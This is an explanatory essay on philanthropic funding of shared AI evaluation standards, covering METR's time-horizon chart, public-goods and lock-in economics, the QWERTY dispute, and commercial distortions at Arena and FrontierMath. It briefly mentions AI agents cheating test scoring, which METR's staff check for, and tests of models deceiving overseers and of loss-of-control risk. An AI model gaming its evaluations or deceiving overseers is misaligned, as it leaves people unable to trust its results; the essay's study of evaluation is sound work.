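# Philanthropic funding of shared AI evaluation standards, and the risk that commercial incentives set them first

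## What are donors paying for when they fund shared AI evaluation?

Philanthropic gifts and grants for shared AI evaluation pay for tests, software and rules of practice that anyone may use to judge AI systems. The companies that build AI also test it, and other firms sell testing as a service. Donors fund separate work partly because they fear that commercial needs will otherwise determine what counts as a good or safe system.

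A well-known example is the "time horizon" chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free computing credit from them.

To produce the chart, METR hires professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent, a model with tools that works through many steps on its own, attempt each of the same tasks six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and only within METR's own mix of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons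 of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours or do everything a person could finish in that time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up, and that OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other's scores. The Substack writer foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the research. The Star also quotes a critic, Nathan Witkin, who considers the chart's methods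 so flawed that it is close to useless. Anyone can download the data and analysis code from METR for free.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and standards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. A benchmark is narrower, consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation startup Humane Intelligence, stresses the difference in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an interview with fathomai. She says an evaluator must also decide what to examine, choose the methods, and analyse and report the results. METR's task collection, for example, is a benchmark, while the evaluation includes the one to two weeks its staff spend setting up a model, looking for runs where the agent cheated the scoring, and deciding whether the estimate is fit to publish.

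Benchmarks have more influence than their narrow scope would suggest, because their scores are easy to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the reports that companies publish with new models and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, points out that a high score on a popular benchmark also helps researchers publish and win grants. Whoever picks the benchmark therefore has some say in what others build.

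A standard can be formal or de facto. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed through its published procedure. A de facto standard is a practice or test that becomes the norm because most people use it, without a formal decision. METR's time horizon is arguably a de facto standard for measuring AI agents, because it is widely used and no rival is as easy to understand.

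Economists would call much of this work a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares public goods with three other types. Private goods, such as an oil reserve, are used up and easy to fence off. Common goods, such as fish in the ocean, are used up but hard to fence off. Club goods, such as a satellite network, can serve many users at once but still exclude those who don't pay. The paper argues that AI safety is a public good, like a stable climate. A company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

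Some tests fit the definition better than others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures whether AI could help someone misuse biology, keeps several of its tests private and licenses evaluations to AI companies, which makes them closer to club goods. There are good reasons to keep tests private, since questions about handling pathogens may themselves be hazardous and a score means little once the answers are in a model's training data. Evaluators can still publish their findings without releasing the questions.

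Capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public comes to favour the interests of those it judges or those who fund it. The risk from funders applies to philanthropists as much as to companies, which is why evaluators such as METR have rules about whose gifts they accept.

### What the money buys

Most visibly, donors are paying for test suites, such as METR's and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virologists wrote and reviewed. A benchmark that donors fund only once stays useful for only a short time. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models had outgrown its tasks. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)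 reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Evaluation also depends on less visible software, which runs the tests, gives the model tools and records what happens. METR wrote its own in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after changing both the software and the task suite. The figures shifted somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. Such checks matter when comparing results from different evaluators, because a difference in set-up can be mistaken for a difference between models.

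Rules of practice tell evaluators how to do the work and what to disclose. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It sets out rules for third-party evaluators, organisations separate from both the developer and the customer. According to fathomai, the field still lacks codes of conduct on independence, accreditation that would let a client tell a competent evaluator from an impostor, and clarity about who is liable when a system passes a test and later causes harm.

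Donors also pay the salaries of staff at evaluator organisations, who have limited time. METR had about 30 staff in spring 2026 and does not promise to test every important model. At one point, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Limited testing is a problem beyond METR. Brundage (2026) finds that AI undergoes less rigorous outside scrutiny, along several dimensions, than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

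### Four sources of money

Philanthropy, government, industry consortia, and commercial customers or investors all pay for evaluation, and one organisation may draw on all four. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), an account of SecureBio's year, lists a multi-year grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, grants from an industry consortium, work under American and European government contracts, and licences sold to several frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose models).

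Philanthropic donors pay to help other people make better decisions, and get no product themselves. When METR received its first large grant, through a collaborative funding initiative called the Audacious Project, it undertook to develop tests of how well AI systems can act on their own and to help companies, governments and researchers run them, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Other gifts are unrestricted, including those made through METR's online donation partner, as METR's *Why donate?* explains. Donors still have preferences about subject matter. METR's supporters pay for evidence about loss of control over AI, whereas the Siegel Family Endowment supported Aspen Digital's plan for benchmarks on hunger and other development goals. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable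 and insufficient" for a field of any size.

Governments want to know AI's risks, but they also want people to use AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says its purpose is to build trust and support "confident adoption", aims that are compatible only if the test results are reassuring. Governments also pay for answers to specific questions. For example, the European AI Office, which helps implement the EU's AI law, has contracted METR to provide technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks.

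Industry consortia pool money from companies that share a problem. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI companies. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists what those companies hope to gain from outside assessment: confirmation of their safety claims, independent methods, and expertise that their own staff lack. The report describes outside assessors as complementing, "where appropriate", a process that internal teams carry out.

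Commercial customers want assurance that they can show to others, such as a regulator, an insurer or their own buyers. Investors in an evaluation company want a return, so they want a service that many clients will buy repeatedly. Neither wish is improper, but both favour questions that clients want answered. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that a "pay-for-play business" will never look fully impartial, and that the remedy is outside accreditors.

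### When a market defines the field first

A market defines a field first when buyers, developers and investors decide what to measure before anyone without a product to sell has proposed a measure. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an insurer might use an AI agent to decide whether a customer's appeal against a refused claim is valid. No benchmark exists for that, so the evaluator and the insurer work out together what good performance means. Chowdhury says that she helps clients to define "good" in every engagement she takes on. The insurer may well care about accuracy and cost, but the customer whose appeal the agent turned down has no say in the definition. If other insurers copy the test, they will leave out her concerns too.

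Developers are in an even stronger position. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Chowdhury complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Early measures tend to become locked in, because past a certain point users would lose more than they gained by switching to a better one. fathomai warns that the field may end up "defined by default" by the largest incumbents, the most aggressive regulators or the next scandal.

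A nonprofit proposed the time horizon first, and companies then began to compete on it. This is roughly what donors hope for, although the time horizon is only one measure of one kind of ability.

### The "standards metaphor"

Some scholars doubt that any benchmark deserves this kind of authority. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and officials talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, which gives them a legitimacy they have not earned.

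Their argument starts from the US standards agency's definition of a documentary standard, which has three features: it is technical, it rests on consensus, and the consensus comes from experts in the subject, often under a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has strict voting rules and requires a balance of interests, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules, requires only "rough consensus". Either way, people outside the sponsoring company can object before the text is final. In other industries, testers then check products against the agreed standard. In AI, testing comes first and replaces the agreed standard. Developers publish benchmarks ad hoc and can choose the ones that flatter them, and a company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation comes to look like an expert on those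 subjects. Authority moves from regulators to evaluators, and from specialists in consumer protection or civil rights to specialists in AI.

Abdu and Jacobs note that industry has often had an outsized role in standards bodies, and that from around the 1980s small consortia of private firms sped up the work by leaving other interests out. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They ask that standards be agreed before the tests are made, and that the public interest be represented in both. Their evidence is a reading of company statements and policy documents, which is convincing about how people talk about evaluations but less so about how far officials defer to them.

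This critique applies to nonprofits too. One of the essay's examples is the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks and calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Donor funding resolves the complaint that companies mark their own work, at least where the donors have no stake in the result. It does not resolve the complaint about procedure. METR's staff, for example, chose software tasks for their own reasons and without a vote.

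The better donor-funded tests offer exposure to criticism in place of consent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed METR's figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Anyone with the skill could have done this, but only after METR had published and its chart had become famous.

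SecureBio's virology test meets another of the essay's requirements, since specialists in the subject wrote it. But developers can still decide how to run a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new AI model, gives results for only the 107 questions that need no images, and states that these results do not represent the full test. A formal standard could include a rule on partial runs.

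Donors can also pay for the missing procedure. Aspen Digital chose food security as its first subject by comparing global opinion polls with United Nations data on which goals were furthest behind. It planned to survey food-security experts worldwide, have them draft the requirements for a benchmark with AI researchers, and then hold a public contest to build it. This work is slow, and when Aspen Digital described the project in 2025, it had a subject and a plan but no benchmark yet.

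## Why pay for shared standards before a market has settled on its own?

A process as slow as Aspen Digital's leaves companies plenty of time to settle on tests of their own. There is an economic argument for funding a shared standard before they do, although a donor might reasonably wait to see what they choose. Shared goods are undersupplied when each beneficiary waits for someone else to pay, which is a reason to fund a standard at any time. The reason to do it early is lock-in, in which users stay with an early standard because switching would cost them too much.

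### Undersupply

Suppose a test suite costs $5 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of five AI developers. It is worth building, because it is worth $10 million to the five together. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $3 million, so none of them pays for it.

The economist Paul Samuelson stated the general rule in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derive it for two people, who divide a private good such as bread between them but each enjoy the whole of a shared good. The derivation makes the first person as well off as possible while holding the second at a given level of satisfaction and staying within what the economy can produce. The result is:

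MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT

A person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of bread they would give up for one more unit of the shared good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of bread the economy must give up to produce that unit. The rule adds the two people's MRSs because both enjoy the same extra unit. An extra loaf of bread feeds only one of them, so what each person would give up for a loaf has to match what the economy must give up to produce it.

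The rule determines how many tasks a test suite should have. If the next task costs $30,000 and each of the five developers values it at $10,000, it is worth adding because its combined value is $50,000, although no developer would buy it alone. The suite is large enough when the combined value of one more task falls to its cost.

The developers could split the cost. If all five paid $1 million, each would come out $1 million ahead. But a developer that dropped out would come out $2 million ahead if the other four carried on, and any developer asked what the suite was worth to it would have reason to give a low figure. Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson concluded neither markets nor voluntary contributions could overcome this problem, but offered no workable alternative. A donor who pays the whole $5 million doesn't need the developers to contribute, but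 still has to guess what the suite is worth.

Five companies that know one another might fund a shared test through a contract under which each pays only if the others do. The Frontier Model Forum is evidence that AI developers can pool money, but they will pool it for things they value. A test of whether AI agents reject insurance appeals unfairly might be worth $20 to each of 500,000 policyholders and almost nothing to any developer. Its total value would be $10 million, but nobody will negotiate a contract with 500,000 people. Undersupply is therefore a better argument for funding tests that protect a scattered public than for funding tests that developers would use on their own products.

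Few real goods fit Samuelson's theory exactly. Stephen Enke, an early critic, objected that highways, hospitals and libraries serve each person less well when they are crowded. Samuelson agreed that most cases lie between public and private, and called his own model "a strong polar case" (quoted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*). Benchmarks also suffer from a kind of crowding, because a public test's scores become less informative as developers train towards it. Reporting rules and testing software do not lose value in this way, so they are closer to pure public goods.

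The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied the theory to standards in "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods" (1983). He argued that each extra user of a standard makes it more useful to the others, by making comparison and interchange easier. Tassey's *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999) likewise describes standards as technical infrastructure with "considerable public good content".

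### Lock-in

The extra benefit from each new user, which Kindleberger described, also makes timing matter. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist Brian Arthur, shows why with a model of two technologies competing for users. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half the users are of type R and half are of type S.

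Suppose in this model that R users gain 10 from standard A and 8 from standard B, while S users gain 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier user of a standard adds 1 to its value. At first R users choose A and S users choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses. If A gets two users ahead, both standards are worth the same to an S user, who still picks B if we assume that ties go to the user's original favourite. Once A is three ahead, S users choose A too, so its lead grows with every new user. The same happens to B if it gets three ahead.

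The table shows the subsidy a donor would have to offer the next user to choose B.

| A's lead | Subsidy for an S user | Subsidy for an R user | B's chance of winning with no subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | above 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | none | above 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | above 1 | above 5 | none |
| 20 | above 18 | above 22 | none |

An early subsidy costs little and has a large effect. Suppose the first user is an R. Without a subsidy, that user picks A, and B's chance of winning falls to one in three. A subsidy of just over 2 gets the user to pick B instead, which raises B's chance to two in three. Once A leads by 20, a donor must pay 18 users in a row to choose B before an S user would choose it without a subsidy. If nine of the 18 are R and nine are S, the subsidies total a little over 207, and A still leads by two.

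Arthur likewise argued that a government with a clear favourite should "tilt" the process at the outset, because a small subsidy later will do nothing and a large one will drive out the other option. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse.

The model assumes that users arrive in random order, which probably understates the problem in AI. Developers have to test their systems before anyone else sees them, so they tend to choose a standard first. If they are the R users, and the S users are regulators or insurers with other concerns, three developers are enough to decide which standard the market adopts.

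Other features of the model make lock-in look less likely, or less harmful, than the table suggests. In the table, if A wins, each S user is 2 worse off and each R user 2 better off than if B had won, so neither standard is better overall. Lock-in is wasteful only if the losing standard would have been worth more in total. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefit of extra users levels off. That seems plausible for benchmarks, because a test that 30 developers use may be hardly more informative than one that 20 use. Many AI benchmarks already coexist.

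In "Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation" (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry can stay with an old standard when all its members would rather switch. They found that it cannot if the firms have identical preferences and know it. If each firm is unsure what the others want, all of them may hold back for fear of switching alone, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. Communication can help, at least where the firms' interests agree. A donor facing such inertia might achieve more by bringing users together, or by publicly committing to a new test, than by subsidising individual users.

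### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the type bars jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only slightly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were appearing that had no type bars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

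Touch typing then arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors had adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines with the layout typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing. David names three causes: machines had to match typists' skills, the whole system became cheaper as more people used it, and retraining was expensive. Changing a machine's keys was cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. He concludes that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

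Evaluators are similarly tied to the tests they already use. A new test has to work with existing software, its scores cannot be compared with years of older results, and staff must learn its quirks. Still, METR changed its software and tasks in 2026, which shows that switching is feasible, at least for an organisation that controls its own measure.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that QWERTY was the wrong system. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reports almost no evidence that it is inferior to the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *Path Dependence* (1998), also by Liebowitz and Margolis, points out that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, and calls it "transparently rigged". Other studies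 found little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis add that a firm with many typists could have switched on its own if the gain had been real.

Their second example is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Betamax had a two-year head start, but buyers preferred VHS, which offered longer recordings and quickly overtook it. Product tests found no clear difference in picture quality.

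According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, defenders of the layout reply that the two economists had an agenda and left out relevant facts about Earl Strong, who ran a 1956 government study. Academic replies have concentrated on how QWERTY came about. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test stories about QWERTY's origin, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that the layout came from deliberate, creative design and was tied to its makers' competitive and patent strategy. That makes QWERTY look less like an accident, and so less apt as a warning about bad standards.

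Part of this dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. David defines a path-dependent process as one in which remote events, including chance ones, influence the outcome, and he says that a single story cannot establish how much of the world works this way. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters. They distinguish three kinds of choice: one that was fine all along, one that people regret only in hindsight, and one that people could have avoided, or could still correct, at a cost below the benefit. They count only the third as a market failure, and say they have found no convincing case in private markets. QWERTY shows that early events can matter a great deal, but on this evidence donors should stop citing it as proof that markets choose badly.

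Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to the theory is more useful to a donor. They use an example from Arthur's 1989 paper in which all users are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 once it has 100 users, while B starts at 4 and reaches 34. The first user picks A, everyone follows, and each ends up with 20 when they could have had 34. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that if somebody owned B, such as through a patent, the owner would pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. If the values rise linearly, the owner would need to pay the first 20 users a total of about 63, after which new users would choose B without payment. Users who foresaw these values would choose B anyway, and if nobody owned the technology, they could agree to adopt it together.

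A free test has no owner who can recover those 63 units, so a donor may have to take the owner's place. Whether the other remedies work depends on who benefits from the test. Buyers of video recorders could judge the recordings for themselves, but policyholders do not choose their insurer's test, and nobody would invite them to join an agreement among the test's users. The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis is therefore strong when a test serves the people who choose it, but weak when the test is meant to protect someone else.

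### Standardising too soon

A donor can also cause lock-in. The subsidy of just over 2 doubles B's chance of winning whether B is better or worse. Arthur was cautious about policy for this reason. He noted that a technology's eventual value may be hard to establish and that exploring many unknown options is expensive.

This problem is severe in AI evaluation because researchers often don't know whether a test measures what its name suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on testing AI capabilities that closed in April 2025, asks for benchmarks with "construct validity", meaning that high scores go with high performance on the real task and low scores with poor performance. It notes that this is often difficult to assess, and that researchers do not yet understand how model size affects many capabilities or how those capabilities relate to one another. Choosing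 a single measure before these questions are answered would therefore be a guess.

A test's content also becomes outdated quickly, as METR's tasks did. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, leading models solved under 2%. By early 2025, OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated that September, meaning models now score too high on it to be usefully compared.

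Saturation gives some protection against lock-in, because users must replace a test that no longer separates one model from another. It also means that money spent getting particular questions accepted soon loses its value. Questions can be replaced every year without much harm, but other parts carry over from one test to the next, including the software, the rules for reporting how many attempts a model had, and the arrangements for giving outsiders access. A mistake in these would last longer, so a donor has more to gain by getting them right and more reason to try several versions before backing one.

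### Tests that companies would build anyway

Companies already pay for a lot of testing, and commercial leaderboards rank their models without charitable funding. If a developer would have built a test itself, a donor who pays for it mostly saves the developer money. The race to sequence the human genome, between a company and a publicly and charitably funded project, raised a similar question on a much larger scale about paying for work that a company would do anyway.

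Whether the $5 million test suite is worth funding depends on how likely developers were to build it anyway. Suppose the donor does not count savings to developers as a benefit. If there is a 30% chance that they would have built the suite, the gift adds an expected $7 million of value (70% of $10 million) and is worth making. At 60%, it adds only $4 million, less than it costs. The break-even point is 50%. This assumes that the developers' version would be just as good and just as open. If they would have kept it private or left out questions that embarrass them, the donor's version adds value even if they were certain to build their own.

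Donor-funded tests can also help companies with their own development work. A public measure of what AI systems can do gives developers a target, and some will train towards it. Open Philanthropy recognised this danger and asked applicants for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets. The concern is greatest for tests of general ability, which customers and investors want anyway. A high score on a test of whether a model deceives its overseers brings less commercial reward.

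### When early funding is justified

These arguments imply that a donor should act before the market does when three conditions hold. The combined benefit to everyone affected must exceed the cost. The people who benefit must be unable to arrange payment themselves, either because there are too many of them or because no owner could recover the expense. Finally, a company must be unlikely enough to supply something as good and as open that the gift adds more than it costs. These conditions would justify a gift in any year.

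An early gift is justified only if switching also becomes harder with time and the donor has some idea which standard is better. Arthur's model can be used to estimate how confident the donor must be. Suppose the better standard is worth 30 more than the other, totaled over all later users, and the first user is about to choose A. Paying just over 2 to change that choice raises B's chance of winning by a third. If the donor is 60% sure that B is better, the expected gain is 2, so the payment roughly breaks even. The expected gain is zero at 50% confidence and 6 at 80%. Once A leads by 20, reopening the contest costs more than 200, which isn't worthwhile even if the donor is certain that B is better, because only 30 is at stake.

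A donor who is little better than 50% sure which test is better should spend the money on finding out. That could mean comparing rival tests against real outcomes, funding two approaches at once, or making it easier to switch later, for example with software that runs old and new tests on the same models so that past results remain comparable. This lets a donor act early without choosing a winner. The model's figures are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI benchmarks, so it is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them.

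### The reasons donors give

Donors seldom argue in these terms. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began its request for proposals with a policy problem. Several plans for governing AI depend on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take some action, such as pausing training, if its model reaches a certain level of capability. Such a promise is of little use unless someone can reliably measure that level, and the foundation feared that evaluation was not mature enough.

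The request gave three reasons. Existing benchmarks were too easy, or too remote from catastrophic harm, to show that a model was dangerous. The science behind them was underdeveloped, so results were hard to interpret and future results were hard to predict. Outside evaluators had too little time and access, and tighter security would further limit their access. The request also called for common standards for running evaluations and warned that developers have "incentives to downplay model risks".

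The request bases its urgency on the speed of AI progress, with tests lagging behind the systems they are supposed to measure. It does not argue that the market will supply too little testing or that a bad test will become entrenched. Its warning about developers' incentives also describes a different problem from undersupply. If companies have a motive to find their own models safe, more testing by companies will not fix that, however much they spend. This reason for funding shared standards would hold even if Liebowitz and Margolis were right about everything.

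The foundation's choices nevertheless fit the economic conditions quite well. Protection from catastrophe benefits nearly everyone. In its request for proposals, the foundation offered money for the basic science of measurement as well as for new benchmarks. It encouraged applicants to build on the free Inspect framework but let them propose the tasks, which prioritizes shared software while leaving room for competing tests.

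The case for donor funding is weakest for the first capability on the request's list, AI systems' ability to do AI research. According to the request, developers have strong economic incentives to improve this ability, and companies normally want to measure what they are trying to improve. A donor can still fund a test that is independent and published, but has less reason to think that no test would exist without its money.

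An earlier round of funding, which the foundation opened in November 2023, offers some evidence that funded benchmarks get used. Government institutes in Britain and the United States ran two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for cybersecurity, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, so the tests reached people who had decisions to make. It is unknown whether somebody else would have built similar benchmarks without the funding. LAB-Bench was also becoming outdated by the time of the later request, since a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of its five categories.

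John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, comes closer to the undersupply argument in an essay on AI in general. He writes that philanthropy has a record of "bridging gaps where political or institutional incentives fall short", and that before entering a field his foundation asks whether philanthropy is well suited to help. He adds that philanthropy "values prudence over speed". Prudence makes sense for a donor who does not yet know what to measure, but where lock-in is a real danger, moving slowly lets whoever acts first choose the standard.

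## What happens when companies' commercial needs shape AI evaluation first?

AI companies and their investors have often acted before donors did, so donors' fears can be checked against real cases. To show that a test is distorted, a critic needs evidence that scores would have been different if every developer had faced the same rules, or that the test leaves out something important to the people it affects. Showing that a company paid for or wrote the test is not enough. The most detailed evidence concerns a leaderboard that began at a university.

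### Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one, with "no context clues", as Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, puts it. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates players' strength from who beats whom. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then:

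chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

Most other tests at the time were multiple-choice exams, whereas Chatbot Arena's questions came from users and changed every day. By April 2025, people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

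Arena's early sponsors included Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The project's founders turned it into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the company had raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and was selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers. Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

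### Private testing on the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. It counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. It found no such versions from academic laboratories.

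Every score depends partly on luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so a developer that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

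The paper also simulates the gain from choosing among many versions, but its two figures are hard to reconcile. One is about 100 points from 10 versions, and the other is about 50 points from 20. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, a rough calculation suggests that luck alone would put the best of 10 identical copies about 15 points above its true strength on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

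LMArena promised improvements in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had had rules on pre-release testing since March 2024, and that a future policy would state that every developer may test several versions. It also argued that the bias from picking a lucky score soon vanishes because a released model keeps collecting votes. If the model collects nine times as many votes as it had in private testing, a 15-point bonus from luck shrinks to 1.5 points. Where versions differ in real quality, LMArena considers helping a developer choose the best one part of a benchmark's job.

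The operators are right about the arithmetic, but the bonus is largest when a model first appears, which is also when a high rank is most useful as publicity. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and a newer Google model on the 21st. Choosing the best version is also fair only if all developers know they may do it and the public gets the version that won.

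The Llama 4 rankings are clear evidence of distortion in AI evaluation. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation, which reached second place on Arena. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. According to Surge AI, a company that sells training data, the tuned version responded to the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

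Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is weaker evidence, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its own judges are better than volunteers, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste. But its examples include voters choosing an answer with invented facts over a correct one.

Taking part in Arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all user questions, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. To test how much such data helps, they trained versions of a model on different data mixtures. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate on a test much like Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard without improving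 its model much in general, although the experiment does not show that any company did so.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, and eight of them had a commercial interest too, because they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and the paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Arena disputes how much private testing matters but does not deny that developers did it.

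Nearly all of this happened before Arena's founders raised money as a company, so pressure to please investors cannot fully explain it. Singh and colleagues suspect that problems built up through "concessions to certain large providers". A leaderboard needs well-known models to attract visitors, and the models' developers decide whether and how to supply them. A charity running the same leaderboard would also depend on those developers. Donors who want to prevent a repeat would do well to attach conditions to their money, such as two rules that Singh and colleagues propose: publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer may test at once.

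### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems and released the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. It first named OpenAI on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Several of the mathematicians said they had not known who was paying.

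OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Branford and Kraft point out that its promise not to train on them was only verbal. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership.

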